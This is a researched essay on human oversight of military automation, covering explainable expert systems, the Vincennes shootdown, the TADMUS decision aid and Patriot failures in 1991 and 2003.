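The Army considered a different use for expert systems in air defence. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, a study for the Army Research Institute, which does behavioural research, Hawley (1994) noted that Patriot and the Q-73, a command system for missile battalions, already worked by rules. Much of that logic was fixed in the software, where operators could not see it.

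Hawley proposed putting an expert system inside the control computer and letting the crew divide its rules between themselves and the computer. A crew might identify aircraft more or less by hand while the computer handled engagements automatically. During a battle, the operators could take tasks back or hand more over. Between battles, planners could write new rules for threats the system had handled badly, without waiting for new software. The crew would understand the rules because they had chosen and adjusted them. This matters in air defence because, as Hawley wrote, operators would not have time to browse through help displays.

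Hawley acknowledged that nobody knew how much involvement an operator needed, and that a crew that could change the system's settings could also lose track of them. He cited an experiment by Adelman and colleagues (1993), in which an embedded expert system gave people in a simulated air defence task more time for high-priority cases, but they handled less critical but still important cases worse than people without the aid. Hawley planned to test his idea on a simulator running on a personal computer. The Army ended the contract for lack of funds before his team had built the version with the expert system, so he never ran the experiments.

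### Soldiers in a training game

The phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" came from an Army training game. In Full Spectrum Command, an infantry captain plans an attack in a town and leads about 120 computer-controlled soldiers through it. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes a system, built under an Army contract, that explains the soldiers' behaviour in the review after each mission. The researchers worried that as the software grew more complex, trainees would stop seeing how their orders affected the soldiers' behaviour, and might blame the software for their own mistakes.

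The game logged every shot, new unit and change of task, often making tens of thousands of entries for one mission. In the review, the captain could replay the mission, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon, covering its mission, progress, organisation, casualties and ammunition. A platoon asked about its mission might report that it was clearing a building by securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building. The system could not explain why the perimeter had to come first. The software followed the sequence by rote, just as MYCIN had followed the tetracycline rule. Van Lent and colleagues suggested a remedy close to Swartout's, in which the software would work out its behaviour from first principles.

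Early versions also explained the behaviour of squads and smaller teams. The developers removed these explanations, partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and partly because they revealed departures from Army doctrine that observers could not see by watching the game's soldiers. The developers had some excuse, since their experts disagreed about what the doctrine meant, but removing the explanations did not correct the behaviour. In a 2003 evaluation by the Army Research Institute, 60 per cent of soldiers rated the game's training value as high, but the results did not cover the explanations.

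*Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane, van Lent and colleagues, 2006) credited van Lent's team with coining the phrase "explainable AI". It also acknowledged that the first explanation systems for simulations had ignored what researchers had learned from expert systems. In its example, a soldier throws a grenade into a room before his team enters. If the programmers have written this as a fixed sequence, the software cannot explain why he threw it. Even where a simulation used rules, a single list might mix real requirements, such as having ammunition, with reasons to stop, such as a friendly soldier in the line of fire, and with internal bookkeeping. Somebody had to label each item by hand. Clancey had found much the same problem in MYCIN.

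Core and colleagues also saw a use for explanations in testing. To find out whether a simulated rifleman checked its rules of engagement, testers usually had to run the simulation until it fired when it should not have. With an explanation system, they could examine a single shot and see whether the check was part of the rifleman's reasoning.

### When there are no rules to replay

By the mid-2000s, engineers knew how to explain a program if somebody had written down both its rules and the reasons for them. They had much less evidence that explanations improved people's decisions, and these projects had not tested them with a weapon crew in action. According to Defense Media Network, AI research had been moving towards learned models since the late 1980s, partly because expert systems were brittle and hard to maintain.

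A neural network, now the most common kind of learned model, could classify the aircraft in the example without any of the three rules. After training on thousands of past aircraft, it would take in the speed, height and transponder signal and produce a score for "hostile", perhaps more accurately than the rules did. But its calculation would consist of multiplications and additions, and none of these steps need stand for "attack profile", so WHY would have nothing useful to print. Swartout's solution would not work either, because nobody decided that 400 knots was suspicious and so there is no reason on record. It is worth recording why people chose the training data, but those reasons would explain little about why the network labelled a particular aircraft hostile.

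An explanation of such a model usually has to come from a separate method that estimates what influenced the output, and the estimate can be wrong. MYCIN's replay could omit the reason for a rule, but it could not include a rule the program had not used. DARPA's explainable AI programme of 2017 to 2021 had to work without that guarantee.

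## What did the Navy learn from the Vincennes?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner, an Airbus climbing out of the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, for an F-14 fighter diving at their ship. The ship's computer had accurate data, but the crew believed something else. Researchers on MYCIN and XPLAIN had worried about a different problem, that people would receive a computer's conclusions without the reasons.

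A team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony, and published its findings in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

### Seven minutes

The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian speedboats when Flight 655 took off. The boats had fired near the ship's helicopter that morning, and Captain William Rogers had chased them north at high speed. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, the chase took the ship into Iranian waters, against standing orders. Rogers opened fire on the boats at 9.43 local time. The airliner took off at 9.47, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iranian fighters also used.

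The ship's Aegis radar picked up the airliner at 47 nautical miles, and the crew challenged its transponder. Any aircraft may reply in a format called Mode III, but only military aircraft reply in Mode II. The airliner replied in Mode III throughout, and the main Aegis computer recorded only those replies. The crewman in charge of identification also had a separate display, which showed replies from a single patch of sky that he had to move by hand. He set the patch on the airliner at take-off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The display showed a reply in Mode II, code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. That reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because layers of air over the Gulf were carrying radio signals unusually far that day.

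A crewman announced a possible F-14 on the ship's internal circuit, and someone labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large screens in front of Captain Rogers. Another crewman challenged the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, which didn't show whether it was civilian because Iranian military aircraft used that mode too. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Meanwhile, a shell had jammed in the forward gun, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, throwing books and loose equipment around the combat centre.

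The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with the climb and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the distress frequency, and he criticised the warnings for not making clear which aircraft they were meant for. Rogers had told his commander that he intended to fire at 20 miles. He waited when the aircraft reached that range, because it was not giving off the radar signals of a fighter. Crew members then reported that it was descending and speeding up, and Rogers ordered two missiles fired at a range of about ten miles, three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of a possible threat.

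The ship's own report later that day does not match its tapes:

| | Crew's report | Aegis recording at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Transponder | Mode II (military) and Mode III | Mode III only |

The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, had a less advanced radar, but her captain, David Carlson, correctly concluded that the contact was an airliner because it was climbing steadily and he saw no sign of a fighter's radar. Cox writes that Carlson did not pass this on because he assumed that Rogers, with Aegis, had a better picture. Rogers did have better equipment, but Carlson could not tell from that what Rogers's crew believed.

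### One number, two aircraft

Part of the crew's mistake may have come from the way Aegis numbered aircraft. Crews refer to each contact by a four-digit track number, and ships share these numbers over a data link. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474, while the *Sides* was tracking it as 4131. When the Aegis computer matched the two tracks to one aircraft, it kept 4131. The number 4474 was then reassigned to an American Navy jet more than 100 miles away, which was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman.

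In Cox's account, Rogers then asked what 4474 was doing and was told it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the Navy jet, and nobody had lied or misread a screen, but Rogers thought it described the aircraft heading for his ship.

The tapes support part of this story. About two minutes before the launch, one operator selected 4474 for five seconds, and his console showed an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots the crew reported and far from the airliner's 385. The altitude fits less well. Fogarty traced one crewman's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner, which fell through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

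Fogarty concluded that no track "crossover" had occurred, meaning only that two aircraft had never shared the number 4131. That does not rule out a crewman using the old number. His published timeline, from which censors removed many entries, does not record the captain's question, and the tapes did not capture what Rogers and his senior officers selected on their own consoles. The mix-up is a good explanation for the reported speed and a plausible one for the reported descent, but it remains unproven.

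### Stress or the display?

Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why trained people had reported the opposite of what their consoles showed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of a story unconsciously bend new information to fit it. The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

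Much of the false information came from the tactical information coordinator. He thought the officer in charge of the ship's air defence was weak and that the boats were making others forget the aircraft. He therefore called out its range and altitude whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting. Fogarty also suggested a simpler possibility, that the coordinator may have read out ranges that others heard as altitudes, or confused the two numbers on his screen.

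The officer who advised Rogers on air warfare passed these reports on as fact. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, pointed out that the officer could have seen the altitude rising by glancing at the readout directly in front of him. The officer told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers had moved him, the ship's best air warfare officer, to the seat beside the captain's, and an inexperienced officer had taken over the post that should have provided a second check.

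Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked as designed and that no American was culpable. He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. The crew believed one another over the computer's correct data, which is the reverse of automation bias. The shootdown also happened under human-in-the-loop control.

The rival explanation starts with the equipment, whose large screens showed each contact's position, course and speed but could not show its current altitude. Altitude appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console, for whichever aircraft the operator had selected. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, he had to remember an earlier number and subtract. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, argue that the airliner's climb went unnoticed because the display did not show past altitudes.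 They cite five psychologists who told Congress that predictable failures of judgement under stress, compounded by complex technology, had contributed to the shootdown.

The display better explains why the altitude error went uncorrected than how it began. A crewman who reads 12,000 feet does not need to subtract anything to know that the aircraft is not at 7,800. But if the large screen had shown the aircraft climbing, Rogers and his advisers would have seen the contradiction without turning to another console, and one crewman's excited reports would have mattered much less. The identification error is a clearer case of bad design. The display showed a reply from one place while the operator was watching an aircraft somewhere else, and nothing warned him of the mismatch. He would have had to know how the equipment worked to suspect that the reply came from the wrong aircraft.

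Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not. He argued that an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, kept coming and ignored warnings would have looked hostile anyway. If Crowe was right, better displays would not have saved Flight 655, and preventing the shootdown would have required different rules for firing or a different position for the ship. His argument is convincing about the transponder, because an attacker could imitate an airliner or send nothing, but less so about altitude, which Fogarty considered one of the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm. Rogers had also already held his fire once because a piece of evidence was missing, which suggests that a correct altitude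 could have made him hesitate again.

Despite his conclusion about Aegis, Fogarty recommended changing it. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, look for a way to make the identification display follow the selected aircraft, and train operators better on that display's settings. He also wanted missile exercises to include drones that behaved like airliners. Crowe proposed an indicator showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and more work on fitting the displays to their users. The defence secretary approved these recommendations and sent them to the Navy. He also withdrew a letter of censure that Crist had issued to the air warfare officer. Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour.

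### A combat centre in a laboratory

The Navy responded to the *Vincennes* incident with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. The programme was also a response to the attack on the frigate USS *Stark* in May 1987, when the captain judged an approaching Iraqi jet harmless and it hit his ship with missiles. Simply making captains slower to fire would have made another attack like that more likely to succeed.

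*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes the laboratory, where six networked personal computers imitated the consoles of an Aegis combat centre and a seventh ran the scenarios. The scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf, among heavy civilian traffic. Friendly and hostile countries flew the same Western aircraft, and some friendly countries had reasons to change sides. The suspicious aircraft in these scenarios eventually flew away, because most incidents at sea end without a shot. The researchers could not score a team by whether it had fired at the right target, so they studied how it reached its decisions.

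Expert observers noted 148 errors in ten pilot sessions. The most common was losing the tactical picture (33 cases), followed by nobody acting on information that someone had passed on (21 cases). In one scenario, a team repeatedly used a neutral aircraft's track number for a hostile one in reports and orders. Most teams also skipped some steps that could have revealed a pilot's intentions. For example, only one team changed the ship's course to see whether the aircraft would turn to follow.

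The pilot sessions also showed that a late or garbled report from a junior player could spoil an experienced captain's decisions. This was realistic, but it made teams hard to compare. In later experiments, Navy personnel working for the researchers played the four supporting roles, and the researchers studied only the captain and the tactical action officer, who helps him fight the ship.

Hutchins and colleagues then ran six such pairs, all serving officers, through four scenarios of about 25 minutes. Each scenario had 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention, in addition to background traffic. The researchers counted an error as serious if an officer lost track of the situation, failed to defend the ship from an aircraft within firing range, or broke the rules of engagement. The mean was 14 serious errors, ranging from 9 to 22, although it is unclear from the paper whether these counts are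 per team or per run. On average, the officers carried out only half the actions the rules required.

Most of the errors were failures to act. Officers forgot whether they had warned an aircraft, or what it had done in response, and confused one contact with another. In the only two wrongful engagements, both of Mirage fighters, officers fired without first identifying the aircraft or without warning it. These officers were therefore more likely to repeat the *Stark*'s failure to defend itself than the *Vincennes*'s mistaken attack. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so the figures are better evidence of the kinds of error that overload produces than of how often they happen at sea.

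### Evidence for and against

TADMUS also drew on a study of 183 decisions in 14 real incidents aboard Aegis cruisers. In about 87 per cent of their judgements about what was going on, officers matched the situation to a pattern they recognised. In the rest, they built a story that connected the facts. They almost never compared several courses of action. Pattern matching is fast and usually works, but it could also lead a crew to mistake an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas late, during a battle, for an F-14.

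The researchers could have built a machine that made the judgement for the captain. They chose instead to show him the information in a form that suited how officers already thought. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe six parts of the display:

- a summary of the selected aircraft's current data, clearly labelled
- a graph of its past course, speed, range and altitude, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's
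- a chart of the required responses, with the earliest and latest moment for each and a record of those already taken
- a "basis for assessment", which listed the evidence for a threat, the evidence against, and what the captain would have to assume
- a comparison of the aircraft's behaviour with what was normal for threats and non-threats
- a list of all important contacts in order of priority, with alerts

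The fourth part addressed the problem on the *Vincennes* most directly. For Flight 655, the evidence for a threat would have included the shared airfield, the closing course and the silence on the radio. The evidence against would have included the climb, the civil air route and the absence of a fighter's radar signals. To call the aircraft hostile, Rogers would have had to assume that an F-14 was climbing towards him with its radar off. He might still have done so, but he would have known it was an assumption.

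This display came closer to a useful explanation than MYCIN's replay of its rules, because it showed the facts that counted against the conclusion. But the software chose from a fixed list of conclusions, so it could not propose one that its designers had not thought of. It also received its data straight from the scenario computer in the laboratory, whereas at sea it would have depended on the ship's sensors and crew. A false Mode II reading entered by a crewman would then have appeared as evidence of a threat.

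In 1993 the researchers planned to hide contacts that the software classified as unimportant. They dropped the plan after officers who tried early versions asked to see the raw data before deciding to fire.

### Eight teams

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports the main test. Eight expert teams each played four scenarios, two with their usual displays and two with the aid added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The teams first trained on both set-ups and played two practice scenarios.

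Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the aid 66 per cent of the time. With the aid, teams sent significantly fewer messages asking one another to clarify the situation, and may have spent significantly less time doing so. They also identified significantly more critical contacts early in a scenario and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats.

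The results are encouraging because the participants were experienced officers and each team served as its own control. But eight teams is a small sample, and the researchers designed the aid themselves. They lacked the resources to test its parts separately, so nobody knows whether the list of evidence helped or whether a plain graph of altitude would have worked as well. The officers disliked the comparison with normal behaviour, and the next version left it out.

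More defensive actions would have helped the *Stark*, but preventing another *Vincennes* means helping a captain hold his fire, which is harder to measure. The earlier experiment had produced only two wrongful engagements in 24 runs, so a test with eight teams would have had little chance of showing that the aid reduced their number.

### What reached the ships

The next version of the aid had an arrow beside each contact to show whether it was climbing, level or descending. Crowe had proposed such an indicator in 1988, and the defence secretary had approved it, but in 1996 Morrison and colleagues wrote that officers using conventional systems still had to work out for themselves whether a contact was climbing or descending.

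Training got further, and by 1999 the Navy's school for surface warfare officers was using the laboratory's simulator in its ordinary courses. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a final experiment they were running there. They planned to compare eight six-person teams that had the aid and about five and a half hours of training with eight that had neither. The training taught teams to spot gaps in their own communication and to review their mistakes together. This suited what had gone wrong on the *Vincennes*, where several people repeated an altitude and nobody checked it. When the paper was written, four teams in each group had finished and the analysis was still under way. In 1998 five other teams had used the aid without the training, to help the researchers refine the procedure. The researchers also planned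 to compare teamwork in these teams with that in the two main groups, to find out what the aid contributed by itself.

According to Johnston and colleagues, parts of the aid's display went to another research project, the Multi-Modal Watchstation, along with the programme's scenarios and methods for scoring teams. The Watchstation was an experimental console meant to let a ship run its air defence with fewer people.

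## Why did Patriot crews shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Unlike the crew of the *Vincennes*, who had ignored correct information from their computer, the Patriot crews relied on their computers, as the Army had trained them to do, and the computers were wrong. US units made 11 Patriot engagements in that war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against the friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were mistakes.

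### A mode from another war

Patriot inherited the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer fought the battle. Hawley considers this reasonable for a nuclear war, in which commanders would accept very high risks. The Army included the mode in Patriot because it already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Operators could switch the mode on and halt an engagement, but they had few other ways to influence what the computer did.

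Using this logic in a crowded sky made false alarms much more likely. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days of combat in 2003, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile warnings would be false. In Safeguard's nearly empty sky, the same software would almost never give a false warning. There were more chances for error than this calculation assumes, because about 60 batteries were watching and several could track the same aircraft. The board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a very rare error could cause a shootdown.

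### The clock at Dhahran

Patriot crews first used the automatic mode in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud missiles. On 25 February a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to engage a Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to the system's clock.

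When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would be a moment later and examines only that patch of sky, called the range gate. If the object is there, the computer identifies it as a Scud and tracks it. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds. A tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, just as a third cannot be written exactly in decimals. The computer could store only 24 binary digits, so each tick lost about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the clock was a third of a second slow, long enough for a Scud to travel several hundred metres.

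| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The designers had expected crews to run the system for only a few hours before moving it. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Patriot loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50 per cent. Because the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours, but Army officials did not work this out. They corrected the software by 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate. They did not say how long, because they assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

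The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting it would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The crew needed one number from the engineers to know when their system was likely to be wrong. The Israelis found the fault because they had attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders also had recorders but did not attach them, because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

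The Army nevertheless came out of the Gulf War confident in Patriot. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reports that the project manager said the system had succeeded against 70 per cent of the Scuds fired, but that two documents behind the figure did not support it. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft when Patriot was in automatic mode. After the war, the Army cut operator training and put less experienced people in the crews.

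### A warning in 1992

Hawley was then working on automation for the Army's air defence school, and tried to persuade the people who developed Patriot and its training to be careful with the automatic mode. He failed, so he wrote a paper but did not publish it. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco published a later version in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). Like Bainbridge, they argue that people who supervise a machine tend to lose track of the situation and lose their skills, so they need different displays and training from people who operate it.

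In 2004 Hawley gave the old paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. One of the inquiry's technical specialists then said the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. But this remark comes from Hawley, and the published version of the paper draws on later research and mentions the 2003 war, so it is hard to judge how specific the original was. Hawley claims only that specialists can predict what kinds of error will occur, and says they are very weak at predicting when or how often.

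### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile destroyed it at nearly 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. A summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), gives the sequence on the ground:

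1. The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its computer began to track the Tornado.
2. The screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery.
3. The crew's equipment challenged the aircraft's transponder and got no answer.
4. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The computer recognised hostile missiles by how they flew and by the lack of a friendly reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met these criteria. The inquiry thought they should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

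The Tornado's failure to reply had a separate cause, probably a loss of power to its transponder. The cockpit did not warn of every such failure, and the navigator had checked the switches and had no reason to suspect a fault. The battery could challenge aircraft in an encrypted format, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler format that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in either format.

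The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had waited. Hawley says they had under ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. In a minute, the crew could have asked the neighbouring battery about the contact, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject the computer's classification.

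US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the US Army's training of crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. These findings can both be true, because a crew that follows procedures can still shoot down a friendly aircraft if the procedures assume that the system has classified it correctly.

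A person probably authorised the shot that hit the Tornado. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, and Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a wrong identification. If so, the Tornado is a clear case where having a human in the loop added very little.

### The F-18

Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. The F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

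By then commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept their batteries in automatic mode, which they needed against ballistic missiles, but put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire. This made the launcher setting as important as the engagement mode:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if an operator authorises it |
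| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

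The missile was a PAC-3, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own radar seeker for the final approach. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found the F-18 and steered into it, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had engaged. In other accounts, including his own from 2007, the computer misclassified the F-18 as a ballistic missile. His later account is more detailed. If it is correct, even a perfect system for identifying aircraft would not have prevented the launch.

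The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not tell that the computer was wrong. The tactical director also failed to predict what the system would do, having either not known or forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley thought unfair and attributed to hindsight. A reprimand would also not have changed the arrangement in which an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire.

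The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so Patriot could effectively no longer defend against them. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so no one died because of the restriction. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still decided on every Patriot shot.

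### How the Army got there

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how his branch had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, not another reconstruction of them. Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry papers, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

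The team began with the designers, who had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, with little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the misclassifications it had found in testing, but never tested this assumption.

Training made matters worse. Crews practised fixed drills, as they did for setting up the equipment, and the Army judged them ready for combat if they performed the drills correctly. According to Government Executive, an Army briefing on lessons from the war found that Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. Units also put inexperienced people in the most important crew positions. Hawley does not blame the operators, concluding that they did what the Army had taught and rewarded.

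US policy for such weapons called for "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) suggests a definition that requires the decision to shoot or hold fire to come from conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the computer's recommendation. Hawley says that in practice officials were satisfied if somebody was at the console. The Tornado shootdown fits his claim that a poorly trained crew makes a system "de facto fully automated".

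### What changed and what did not

In Hawley's view, the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. It added checks before launch and trained crews on situations like those of 2003, teaching them to question the computer's classifications. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It does the same job as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. The Army also tried a larger command post, similar to the combat centre of an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought two people in a van could run an air battle.

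Training changed much less. Hawley's team showed with one operational unit that crews could learn by practising hard cases repeatedly with expert instructors. Air defence units could then buy the extra simulators, but the Army did not adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. The Army also kept moving people to other jobs before they had mastered this one, although research suggests that even competence takes several years of full-time work.

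For a 2006 test of new Patriot software, crews completed their training without reaching the required standard, and during the test they too often made errors like those of 2003. The request to release the software mostly ignored these problems and reported that all was well. Army rules help explain this. If a test reveals an equipment fault, the programme's manager must produce a plan to fix it, and the Army's evaluator tracks its progress. The evaluator can also report training faults to the commands responsible, but cannot make them respond.

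Hawley was reporting on how his own advice was received, which weakens his account, but others agreed with him about training. The Army's board of inquiry thought Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing found that the system demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In his latest report, from 2017, Hawley wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

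### The other nine engagements

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and one as probable, and no missile caused damage or loss of life. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. Raytheon, which builds Patriot, said the board's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed.

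Raytheon may well have been right, but the board complained that the design did not suit the war. A largely automatic system makes sense against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only nine missiles in a month. The board wanted operators to have more control, and expected that crews in future wars would have to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time. This is harder than fighting either alone, because a system set to react fast enough to a salvo of missiles is dangerous for friendly aircraft nearby. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, thought operators could have more control without adding much time. This is plausible if they had a minute to decide about the Tornado, but much less so if they had under ten seconds.

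The board also put much of the blame on problems outside the Patriot system. The friend-or-foe equipment performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the will to fix it. Batteries could not combine their own data with data from other radars. Better friend-or-foe equipment would probably have saved the Tornado, since the British inquiry found that an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement, but it would have helped the F-18 less. Hawley's explanation, that crews trusted the automation and did not understand its modes, applies to both shootdowns.

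### The Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis to show how two organisations can use similar automation differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigns several sailors to identify each contact and teaches them that the responsibility is theirs. They can identify contacts by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 manual, the Navy warned that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty.

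However, under the same manual, crews had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the right reply. A Navy crew following this rule might well have fired on the Tornado too. Kahn and colleagues accept that the Navy's approach is not fail-safe either, since it did not prevent the *Vincennes* shootdown. It is impossible to say which approach is safer, because there are only a few accidents to compare, they happened in different wars, and the ships had much larger crews. But since the technology was much the same, the comparison does show that an organisation can choose how far its operators defer to a machine.

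### Normal accidents

Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and are tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He called these accidents normal, though they may be rare, because they follow from how the system works, so replacing the people or parts that failed will not prevent the next one.

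The F-18 shootdown fits this description closely. Interference, a false track, the automatic mode, launchers on standby, an ambiguous order and a missile with its own seeker combined within moments, and none of them alone would have killed the pilot. The standby setting was a safety measure, adopted because of the Tornado shootdown. Perrow warned that safety devices add parts to a system, which gives it more ways to fail.

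Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organisations, are more hopeful. They describe "high-reliability organisations", such as nuclear submarines, air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier flight decks, which do dangerous, complicated work with few accidents. People in them expect things to go wrong and look for small errors before they grow. Hawley says that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. He adds that several of these organisations had to build their own subcultures, often at odds with their parent institutions. This would be difficult for a Patriot battery, because building a subculture takes experienced people who stay together, and the Army keeps moving them.

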